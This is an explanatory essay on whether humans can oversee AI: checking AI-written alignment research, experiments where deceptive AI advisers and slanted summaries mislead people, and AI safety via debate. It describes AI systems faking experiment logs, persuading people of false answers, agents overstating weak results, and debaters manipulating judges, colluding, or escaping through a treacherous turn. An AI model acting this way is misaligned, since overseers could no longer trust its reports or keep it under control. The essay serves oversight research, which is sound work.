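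## AI-written research judged by human experts

The purpose of a program meant to contain a dangerous model is clear, but someone who asks an AI how to align its successors may not know what a right answer would look like. Some alignment researchers still hope to hand much of their work to AI, because there are few of them and they may have little time. A mistake could lead a company to release a dangerous system, and the main safeguard is often experts' judgment of a written argument.

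### Plans that nobody can check

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, AI at least as capable as people in nearly every field, will kill everyone. He argues that survival requires a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a lethal AI. His usual illustration is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. People can't do anything like that now, so he reasons that an AI that could do it must know things about the world that they don't, and that they couldn't work out all the effects of its plan by reading it. He concludes that no output is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check first.

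He compares such a plan to the design of an air conditioner shown to someone in the thirteenth century. The reader could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics that nobody knew then. But if the reader could build and run it, they would feel the cold air. People can often test what they don't understand, but they can't test a pivotal act this way because the first full trial is the act itself.

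Christiano replied within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He called the claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", saying that in practical research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation" in virtually every field. He gave little argument for this, but examples are easy to find. An engineer who couldn't have invented a new battery can still test how long it lasts by charging and draining it a thousand times.

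Christiano also argued that AI could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the risk, so the outcome doesn't depend on one pivotal act. People would then have to check a long series of results.

In the same post he agrees that there is probably no reward signal, including human approval, that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise as hard as possible. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how much useful research people can get from AI and check before it becomes that capable.

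In 2026 a LessWrong contributor reread Yudkowsky's list and judged its point about checking to be wrong. By then, models were much better than the contributor at finding security flaws. They could read an application's entire source code and test dozens of unusual cases within minutes. Yet the contributor could have understood almost everything they did if given an explanation, because much of their advantage came from speed and stamina.

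A critic replied that a pivotal act would be far more complicated. People might need months or years to understand a design for microscopic machines that destroy GPUs and to make sure the machines would attack nothing else, and they may not have that long. Another critic said that developers improve models fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, whereas the most important alignment research is conceptual and hard to check. Someone else cited strong published results from automated safety research, but the second critic did not think such work would be enough to align a superintelligent system.

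The security example shows that an AI can outperform people at a task and produce work that can still be checked, though it does little to refute a claim about much more powerful systems. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released that October, is a stronger example because Lean had verified it before anyone understood it. Alignment plans are harder to check because nobody has a formal statement of what they must achieve.

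### Counting the documents that look good

Earlier in 2022, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, had proposed something more modest than a pivotal act. In *A minimal viable product for alignment*, he argued that people could build an AI good enough to help them find better alignment techniques, rather than having to solve alignment once and for all.

In the comments, johnswentworth objected that Leike had ignored the main problem, which is that selecting the strategies that look most promising to a human reviewer also selects strategies that fool the reviewer. Christiano answered that the size of this problem depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people recognise good work far more easily than they produce it. Some other fields depend entirely on complicated judgments, and he placed alignment somewhere in the middle. In johnswentworth's view,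 evaluation is easy only where people have precise concepts that hold up under pressure, and alignment doesn't have them yet.

He then made the case by counting:

1. Consider every possible ten-page document.
2. Some of these documents would look to a human reviewer like good alignment proposals.
3. Fewer of them both look good and are good.
4. Being good is an extra, complicated requirement, and in such a large set any requirement of that kind shrinks the number of documents exponentially.
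5. So almost all the documents that look good are bad, which makes it much easier to trick the reviewer than to write a good proposal.

He added that it makes little difference to the argument if the reviewer has help.

Suppose a good proposal must meet ten requirements that the reviewer can't see. One might be that the successor can't switch off its own monitoring. If each requirement rules out half of the remaining proposals, only 1 in 1,024 proposals that look good is actually good.

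Another commenter chose much more extreme figures, suggesting that of all texts of a certain length, 2²⁰⁰ might look promising to a reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ might be correct. When asked how long the reviewer would have, the commenter guessed how many texts would still look promising after different amounts of thought. The last column of the table below follows from those guesses.

| Time for review | Texts that still look promising | Promising texts for every correct one |
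|---|---|---|
| A quick rating during training | 2³⁰⁰ | about 10⁶⁰ |
| One day | 2²⁵⁰ | about 10⁴⁵ |
| One month | 2²⁰⁰ | about 10³⁰ |
| Five years | 2¹⁵⁰ | about 10¹⁵ |

These ratios give the odds that a promising proposal is correct only if its author picks at random among the texts that look promising. In that case even five years of review would be hopeless, but nobody writes that way. With ten hidden requirements, an author who meets each one 95% of the time writes a good proposal about 60% of the time. For an author who meets each one 80% of the time, the figure is about 11%. The number of bad documents that would fool the reviewer is the same for all these authors.

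Christiano asked whether the argument applied "just as easily to a human as to a model". Human researchers choose from the same set of ten-page documents. If the outcome depends only on how many of those documents are persuasive but bad, a person trying to write what looks like good alignment work will nearly always produce one of them. Christiano thought this "kind of true and kind of not true".

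The objection that the counting argument proves too much succeeds, because the count depends on neither the subject nor the author. Of all the possible ten-page plans for rewiring a house that would look sound to a homeowner, only a tiny fraction are sound, but qualified electricians mostly draw up sound ones.

Christiano also found it suspicious that the argument did not depend on the reviewer's ability. He said that how well people can evaluate claims about alignment must affect whether they can delegate the work. He thought it was obviously wrong to claim that evaluation is no easier than generation until the evaluator is almost perfect. johnswentworth agreed that this sounded like the crux of their disagreement, and they did not discuss it further.

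The count also leaves out effort. Suppose a teacher asks for the product of 12,345 and 67,890 but checks only the first four digits. There are 100,000 nine-digit numbers that begin with 8381, but only 838,102,050 is correct. A student with a calculator will hand in the correct answer, since that is the easiest way to get the first four digits. A student without one may estimate those digits and make up the rest, which will almost certainly produce a wrong answer.

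So bad work that passes review is a serious danger when good work takes extra effort that the reviewer doesn't reward. Alignment research may well be such a case, because making a proposal read well takes fairly little effort, while making sure it would work on a system that doesn't exist yet may take a great deal.

### What reviewers know about a human author

johnswentworth replied to Christiano that human authors have an advantage. People who write a proposal can examine the thinking that led to it, so they can trust the process as well as the result. Those who are good at explaining how they think can pass some of that assurance on to an audience that knows what to look for. A person also finds it harder to fake a whole train of thought than to fake a conclusion. An AI's thinking is probably very different from ours, so it may be easier for the AI to make up reasoning that people can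 follow than to reason that way from the start.

This distinction is sensible, but drawing it means giving up the counting argument, because it depends on how the author works rather than on how many bad documents exist. It also helps authors more than readers. A company that receives a proposal from a stranger can't examine the stranger's thinking, so it relies mostly on knowing how people usually behave. One commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* pointed out that human proposals may contain honest mistakes, but probably nobody chose them for looking secure when they aren't. Reviewers of human work already depend on the author's good intentions, usually without noticing.

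Christiano suggested imagining that people delegated the research to sociopathic humans, and he expected this to give much better estimates than counting documents. A laboratory whose brilliant staff cared only about their bonuses would have to insist on seeing raw data and repeat the important experiments itself. It would probably still learn something from them, particularly about questions it could settle by measurement.

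Another commenter argued that the worry arises only if developers train the AI on human ratings of alignment research. If they train it to imitate human research, in that commenter's view, its proposals should be no more misleading than human ones, and it could still speed up the field a great deal. The commenter accepted that such an AI might have picked up unwanted aims in training. Imitation also gives up some of the benefit, because it doesn't directly train the AI to do better research than the people it learned from.

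One commenter gave a different reason for thinking the argument proves too much. If alignment proposals are no easier to evaluate than to write, then human researchers are in trouble too, because they will struggle to convince anyone to adopt a good one. Another expected the opposite problem, that it would be too easy to convince people of bad proposals, and cited the histories of philosophy and cryptography.

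Christiano replied that recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one, and that recognising an attack is easier than coming up with it. The other commenter answered that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, may have taken only about a tenth as much work as learning to recognise a good cipher, which included discovering the kinds of attack it would have to resist. Nobody has yet proved that AES is secure.

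Both points are persuasive, and together they are rather discouraging for alignment. An expert may be able to judge a proposal in a week, but only after the field has spent decades learning what to look for. AI could speed up that learning, but people would then have to judge the AI's lessons as well as its proposals.

### Why a long review might favour honest work

Christiano accepted that in a short evaluation, fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work. He thought this changes quickly as the evaluation gets longer and equally well-informed critics point out flaws, though he said it depends on the kind of work.

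Suppose an AI reports, without having run the experiment, that a new monitoring method catches 99% of attempted sabotage. A believable table of results may satisfy someone who reads the paper in an hour. But if a critic asks for the logs of individual runs, the AI must invent thousands of records that agree with the table, while an honest author already has the logs. If critics run the method themselves on a model the author has never seen, invented records don't help. At some point, building a method that catches sabotage takes less work than keeping the false story consistent.

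This works only for flaws that critics can recognise. Imagine 1,000 bad proposals, of which 800 contain a flaw that each critic has a 30% chance of finding. The other 200 depend on a mistake that no human expert would notice. Ten critics working separately would miss about 23 of the 800 and all of the 200. Ten more would find almost all of the 23 but none of the 200. If developers then trained the AI on the critics' verdicts, it would learn to write proposals more like the 200.

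Nobody has measured how common such unnoticeable mistakes are in alignment research. The rate probably differs between kinds of research. Repeating an experiment will often expose a wrong result, but a mistake in an argument about how future systems will behave might go unnoticed by any number of readers who share the argument's assumptions.

Leike took a position between Christiano's and johnswentworth's. He strongly agreed that people would eventually find it very hard to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good. He thought training on human ratings should be enough to align the AI he had in mind if unaided people could tell the two apart, or could at least avoid accepting bad proposals. He considered this unlikely but didn't rule it out for the first systems able to do useful alignment research. He was more optimistic about people with AI critics to help them find flaws.

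Leike cared much more about avoiding bad proposals than about finding every good one. If an AI writes 1,000 proposals and ten are good, reviewers who accept one of the ten and reject everything else still have a plan that works, and they can always use more computing power to generate another 1,000. Reviewers who accept all ten along with ten bad ones are as likely to adopt a bad plan as a good one, and more computing power can't make up for their being too easily convinced.

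Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* develops Leike's idea and concludes that people have "a real shot" at doing this safely, although failure is also plausible. Carlsmith would start with research that people can check more easily, such as experiments, and use a great deal of it to help automate conceptual research safely. This plan fits the evidence about checking fairly well, but it will work only if the easier research teaches people how to judge the harder kind. An AI's good record on experiments would not teach them that by itself.

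### How experts judged AI research in 2026

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for experiments and open access to the internet. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers.

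Fooling the reviewers was much harder here than in ordinary peer review, because they had worked on the same questions for months and the agents couldn't look up the reviewers' answers. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and were confident or certain in their verdicts.

The agents had done all the engineering without human help. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by some of the researchers, says that the experts found the agents' proposed directions impressive. But the agents quickly abandoned those directions after testing them on poor or artificial data, then presented negative results from small tests as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

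In R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, both reviewers criticize the agent's writing. David Africa calls the prose "dense and heavily hedged" and says it often obscured what the agent had done. Viet Nguyen found it impossible to quickly separate what mattered from what didn't.

Some of the hedging came from how the agents responded to criticism. They had instructions to send their drafts to AI reviewers, and over dozens of rounds of revision the agents' own review never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues found that the AI reviews had raised many of the faults that the human experts later identified. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. According to R&D World, they also gave too much weight to the most lenient review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

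This complicates Christiano's claim about long evaluations, because more criticism makes honest work the easier option only for an author who can do it. These agents could not fix the weaknesses in their research, however many reviews they read, but they could easily add caveats. The experts still rejected the papers, so the caveats did little to hide the weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

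The experts caught the faults in both papers, which is some evidence that these models can't get poor research past attentive reviewers just by writing it up. It is weaker evidence about a model that developers have trained on those reviewers' verdicts. The reviewers had also already answered the agents' questions themselves, and nobody will have that advantage with a truly new alignment proposal.

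Two rejections also don't show that experts can tell good AI research from bad. Africa and Nguyen knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. Both also co-wrote the evaluation. Reviewers determined to reject anything by an AI would have reached the same two verdicts. A better test would mix good papers with bad ones, hide who wrote them and count how many of each the reviewers accept. Still, prejudice doesn't easily explain the specific faults Africa and Nguyen described, such as conclusions that didn't follow from the data.

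Most research gets a much less careful reading than these two papers did. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that because AI papers are cheap to produce, a developer can submit many of them and report only the acceptances. If a bad paper has a 10% chance of getting in, a developer who submits 50 can expect about five acceptances. A company could collect favourable reviews of a doubtful safety plan in the same way, even if its model were no more persuasive than an average graduate student.

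## Summaries and advice the reader does not check

The two researchers who rejected the AI-written papers had spent months on the same questions. Most people who ask an AI for a summary or for advice are trying to avoid that kind of work. A manager who asks for a one-page summary of a 90-page contract saves time only if she doesn't then read the contract. She needs another way to decide how far to trust the summary, and the obvious one is how well the AI has served her before.

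### Learning which adviser to trust

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people can do this. Participants in their four experiments first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, choosing between two answers and rating their confidence. One question was whether the Earth, if shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball. The questions were so tricky that students got about half right, no better than guessing.

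Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. Apart from some human advisers in the fourth experiment, the adviser was an OpenAI model, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. It was told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, and was allowed to make false claims. Participants were warned only that their adviser might not always be correct.

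The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. Some participants also learned the correct answer after each decision. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people it persuaded.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Won over by an adviser always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
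|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One the person had confidently right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | One the person had confidently right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | One the person was confident about | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | One the person was confident about | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

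With feedback, people in the first experiment trusted a bad adviser less, but 61% still sided with one they had just seen get four answers wrong. Many of these people were close to guessing, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. In the second experiment, without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference.

These two experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in ways that mattered. The third experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder by using, as the fifth question, the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always argued for a false answer. With feedback, the adviser that had previously been right persuaded 67% of the students, compared with 21% for the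 one that had been wrong, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

Without feedback, the consistently wrong adviser persuaded 48% of the students and the consistently right one persuaded 38%. The students showed no sign of being able to tell the two advisers apart. The gap could easily be chance (p = 0.35), so it isn't evidence that people prefer bad advice.

The students did notice some of the errors. In the first four conversations without feedback, when a student disagreed with the adviser, the adviser persuaded the student 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it was not. Students often rejected a false claim but kept trusting the adviser that had made it. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

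The experiments probably exaggerate how helpless people are. Participants earned nothing for a right answer and were told not to look anything up. The advisers also argued for whatever the researchers had assigned, which chatbots don't normally do. The results show what can happen when an adviser is bad, but not how often real advisers are bad.

### When a good record makes a lie more effective

Feedback protects people from an adviser that is usually wrong. It helps much less against one that is right until an important question comes up, and it may even make things worse. In the third experiment, an adviser that feedback had shown to be right four times talked 67% of students out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of. An adviser with the same record, but no feedback to confirm it, persuaded 38%. The students who gave in were behaving sensibly, much like the politician who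 trusts an AI adviser that has been right for months, but four short conversations were enough to earn the students' trust.

Experts with the evidence in front of them can make the same mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The review warns against applying these numbers directly to practice, since there was no real product. But the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy even though a suggested rating involves almost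 no persuasion.

Advisers are more persuasive when they give reasons, though. Half the students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a line naming one answer as correct. On the last question, these hints persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% for conversations. Feedback affected trust in the hints in much the same way. With feedback, hints persuaded 25% of students if the source had been right before and 6% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People may simply have been learning whether the source tended to be right, without building a deeper relationship with the AI.

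The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisers, and all its participants received feedback. Across all five conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with them from the start, people ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was an AI and 65% when it was a human. The human advisers were amateurs, other participants who had been just as puzzled by the questions. A perfect record made the AI much more persuasive but barely helped the humans, perhaps because they often explained correct answers badly. For example, one supported a true claim about a balloon by saying that helium defies gravity.

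### How much being right helps

If true claims were much easier to defend than false ones, people could rely on advice without any feedback. Jones and colleagues combined the conversations in which the adviser's honesty on the question did not depend on its record. They found that the truth has an advantage when the listener is already confident. At 90% confidence, the AI was about 17 percentage points more successful when it argued for the truth. At 50% confidence, the advantage was about one point. With the one-line hints, there was no advantage.

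This is probably because people can find the flaw in a false argument only if they know something about the subject. But people mostly ask for advice about things they don't know. People's confidence was also a poor guide to what they knew, since 45% of the answers they had given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves as more expert in a field were no harder to persuade, although those who said they enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade.

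Some falsehoods were difficult even for the AI to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, and GPT-4.5 gave up in 54% of the conversations where it had to argue for day 5. This is slight evidence against the idea that AI can argue anyone into any claim. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, but by then the researchers had removed the sourdough question and several others like it.

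### How summaries change conclusions

A summary can mislead without containing a false claim, because it shows readers only a selection of the information. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, measured the effect of selection alone. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most people also saw a 100-word summary that GPT-4o had written from the same results, with instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

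The summaries added no information to the page, but people who saw a summary of the benefits rated the product or practice 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary. Those who saw a summary of the harms rated it 0.40 points lower. The evidence for the other side was on the same page, and people spent about as long looking at it whether or not there was a summary. However, they couldn't click on the results and had no particular reason to care about the subject.

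A summary can also have a slant that nobody asked for. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, gave 1,912 Americans accurate accounts of the 1919 Seattle general strike and of student protests in 1968. The accounts came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o. People then answered questions on related issues, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57. Readers averaged 3.67 when the researchers had told GPT-4o to take a liberal view, and 3.36 when they had told it to take a conservative one.

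A tenth of a point is a small effect, and the study covered only two events. It also treats Wikipedia as the neutral standard, which not everyone would accept. But in the large experiments on political persuasion, the models were meant to change people's minds, whereas the model in this study was told only to write as a historian and teacher. If millions of people get their history from the same model, even a small slant could matter.

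Reading the source can correct a slanted summary. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products after seeing an AI summary of the reviews and then four actual reviews, or the reverse. The researchers had edited Amazon's own summaries to make favourable and unfavourable versions. A summary moved people's attitudes by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale, and it had more influence if they saw it before the reviews. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, the reviews moved people about 0.7 points further than the summary did. The damage was therefore largely reversible for people who read both, but someone who uses a summary to save time doesn't read the reviews. Participants also tended to underestimate how much the summaries had affected them.

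A much smaller experiment at the University of California San Diego found a much larger effect. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, 70 people read either product reviews or chatbots' summaries of them. Those who read the original reviews said they would buy the product in 52% of cases, and those who read the summaries in 84%. The researchers had picked reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions, so the gap may not be typical. An earlier version of their paper, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found that when a summary changed the tone of a product review, it most often turned a positive review into a neutral one, which would presumably put buyers off.

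Sometimes the slant comes from whoever wrote the source. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* found that Amazon products likely to have fake reviews received more positive AI summaries than other products with similar ratings. The sales ranks of these products also improved more than their competitors' after the summaries appeared. The study had to infer which reviews were fake, but the problem is plausible, and readers who distrust an anonymous five-star review may still trust a summary of hundreds of them.

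### What a spot check can find

The manager with the contract could check the summary independently by comparing a few of its claims with the text. If 5% of the claims in a very long summary are false, the chance that 20 randomly chosen claims are all true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so checking 20 finds at least one error about 64% of the time.

If all 20 claims are true, the manager can be fairly sure that the summary's error rate is below 14%, because a rate of 14% or more would produce this result less than 5% of the time. To rule out a rate of 5% or more with the same confidence, she would have to check 59 claims and find no errors.

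Now suppose the summary has 200 claims and one is false. Checking 20 at random finds it 10% of the time, and she would have to check 190 to have a 95% chance. An error rate of 0.5% is excellent unless the false claim is an important one. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026) describes a hospital tool that summarises patients' records. One summary called the narrowing of a patient's heart valve "severe" when the record said "moderate", an error that could have led to the wrong treatment.

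Random checks of a summary's claims can't find omissions. For example, a summary of a drug trial might correctly report the dose, the number of patients and a large benefit, but leave out that the trial excluded everyone over 65. A doctor with an 80-year-old patient could check every sentence and find nothing wrong. Most automatic measures of a summary's accuracy have the same limitation, because they test only whether the source supports the summary's claims (*COVERAGE-TRACE*, 2026).

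Such gaps seem to be common. The ten doctors who commented on the hospital tool mostly liked it, but when they found it inaccurate, they complained more often about missing information than about invented information. Expert reviewers can catch some omissions, but not reliably. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions researchers had planted. They did no better with planted factual errors.

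Human summaries have gaps too. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025) found that GPT-4 was less likely than practising clinicians to omit important information from summaries of simulated patient records. Overall, the AI summaries scored 7.00 out of 10 and the clinicians' 7.39. The clinicians typically needed about seven minutes to read a record, and a standard appointment with a British family doctor lasts ten. A doctor who refuses to use the AI summary may well skim the record and miss more.

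If time is limited, the manager does better to check the facts that matter most to her decision. Before reading the summary, she can write down the few that would change her mind, such as how either side can end the contract and who pays if a delivery is late, and then look them up in the contract. That would catch a false statement or an omission on any of those points. It won't catch a harmful clause she didn't think to look for, such as one that gives the supplier rights over her company's data. Random checks are still worth doing because they show whether the summary is careless in general.

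Checking claims could make omissions worse if developers also used the results for training. A model that is penalized for false claims but not for omissions can score well by writing true sentences that together give the wrong impression. Training on readers' approval can also reward this.

### Bad advice without a superhuman adviser

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants accepted good and bad advice at nearly the same rate. In the first experiment, when people were unsure of their own answer, the AI persuaded them 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance. If 30% of an adviser's claims are true, a claim that these people accept has a 28% chance of being true, so their acceptance is no evidence for it. For people who are 90% confident in the opposite answer, the researchers estimate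 rates of 77% and 60%, and acceptance raises the chance only from 30% to about 35%.

The adviser in that experiment was GPT-4.5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. So when readers know little about a claim, don't check it and never find out whether it's true, the objection to oversight is roughly right, even without an AI that can talk people into anything.

The parallel argument about ordinary readers then holds equally well, but its conclusion is no longer absurd. Nobody should rely on an adviser just because its advice sounds right, and most people would accept this about a financial adviser whose results they never see. It doesn't follow that reading the advice is dangerous. The one-sided summaries moved opinions by less than a point, and people who also read the reviews mostly sided with the reviews. It also doesn't follow that readers should ignore an adviser whose work someone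 else has checked against known answers.

Evaluators can often change the conditions that made these participants so easy to mislead. A company can give its reviewers the sources and a week to read them. It can also mix problems with known answers in with the real ones and tell the reviewers afterwards how they did. In the third experiment, feedback on only four questions cut a bad adviser's success from 48% to 21%. But reviewers have no known answer to check a plan for controlling a more capable successor against. A model that did well on all the test problems could still mislead them about that plan, and its good record would make them more likely to believe it.

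## Debates between two AIs before a human judge

People who review a plan for controlling a more capable AI have no known correct answer to check it against, and a model with a good record on their test problems could still mislead them about the plan. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed giving such reviewers a second AI, as capable as the first, that wins by showing them what is wrong with the first one's answer. Both AIs try to be as convincing as they can, and the researchers hoped the truthful one would usually win.

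### How the game works

1. People put a question to two AI systems, Alice and Bob.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
5. One wins and the other loses, so neither gains by helping the other.

Developers would train the debaters by having one model debate itself many times, much as Go programs learn by playing against themselves. After training, people could ask the model for an answer without holding a debate, because it would have learned to give answers it could defend.

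The scheme depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose Alice says that a plan will keep a successor under control. Bob says the successor could switch off the monitoring program. Alice replies that the program runs on a separate machine, and Bob replies that the successor can read that machine's password on line 40 of a settings file. The judge couldn't review the whole plan, but can check line 40. If the password is there, Bob wins, even if Alice has made fifty other true points.

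Irving and colleagues support the claim with a comparison to complexity theory. They show that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with ordinary computing power can settle every problem that Shamir's interactive proofs can. The judge relies on an opponent who wants to find the mistake, instead of the hidden coin tosses that the verifier uses in Shamir's proofs.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice says 26. The judge asks her to split the count between the two halves of the range, and she says 15 and 11. Bob objects to the 11, because there are only ten primes from 51 to 100. Alice has to split that half in the same way, and Bob again picks the part where she is lying. Eventually they are arguing about a single number, 91, which Alice must call prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets 13 and rules for Bob. For a range up to a billion,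 they would need only about 30 rounds.

Irving and colleagues compare the human judge to one that never makes a mistake in arithmetic, but they call this an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether human judges are good enough. Their main experiment used a simple image classifier as the judge. Two AI players saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to the classifier, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the players chose them. Unlike debaters who use words and can lie about almost anything, these players couldn't lie about a pixel.

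If AI can talk people into anything, one AI can make the judge accept a plan and the other can make the same judge reject it. They can't both succeed, so the premise doesn't determine who wins. Perhaps whoever speaks last would, which would make the verdict worthless. People could check by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. Irving and colleagues say that if every new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end, the method isn't working.

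### When a debater attacks the judge

Irving and colleagues also consider a debater that tries to manipulate the judge into doing something harmful. They accept that a strong enough misaligned AI may be able to do this through text alone, and cite Yudkowsky's box games. But they think a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough, so they would keep statements short enough that an attack needs many of them. If one debater starts an attack, the other can win by pointing it out.

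They add that people may be able to detect the first successful attacks safely, for example if a model in training suddenly starts to win whenever it speaks first. Detection would not help against a "treacherous turn", in which the first successful attack also frees the AI. They hope fully trained debaters won't attempt an attack.

Irving and colleagues are uneasy about relying on that hope. People are safer if the debaters stay honest throughout training, and also safer if debate can correct a debater that suddenly turns dishonest. But if the debaters' honesty is people's only protection, debate probably can't recover from a large lapse in it. Similarly, Alice might hack the software that runs the debate so that both sides win forever, and again the main defence is that Bob can win by exposing her.

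Bob's warning helps only if it comes before the harm. If an attack takes six statements and Bob speaks after each one, he has five chances to stop it, but if it takes only one, he has none. Nobody knows how many statements a very capable AI would need. Alice could also save her attack for the last statement of the debate, which nobody answers.

Bob can also raise false alarms. If the judge stops reading and rules for Bob whenever he warns of manipulation, Bob will win every debate by giving a warning. If the judge instead stops reading but gives Bob only a 25% chance of victory, Alice wins 75% of the time even when she really is attacking and Bob catches her. To avoid both problems, the judge has to make Bob explain what is manipulative about Alice's words and weigh his explanation while perhaps already influenced by her. This works only if exposing manipulation is easier than manipulating,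 and Irving and colleagues give no separate argument that it is.

The other difficulty is that both debaters may be harmful. Bob exposes Alice to win the debate, but if he wants an AI to escape more than he wants to win, he may keep quiet. The debaters need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. The easiest way to match them is to use the same network for both, but then they may share an unwanted aim, a weakness the counterfactual oracle also had.

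*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out what else developers would need before they could rely on debate. One requirement is evidence that the debaters explored their options thoroughly during training. If two debaters are colluding, either could win more often by betraying the other, so evidence that neither can gain this way would count against collusion. How to get that evidence is an open research problem.

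### Debates with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and related methods on 507 people. The questions covered ten subjects in science and technology that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Participants first chose which of two statements they believed. In the main debate condition, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

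Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Another group questioned a single AI adviser that defended one of the two statements, and their accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Combining several people's judgments improved accuracy. When groups voted and confident members' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

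Debate helped less consistently when weaker AI models were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger judges already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from the debates.

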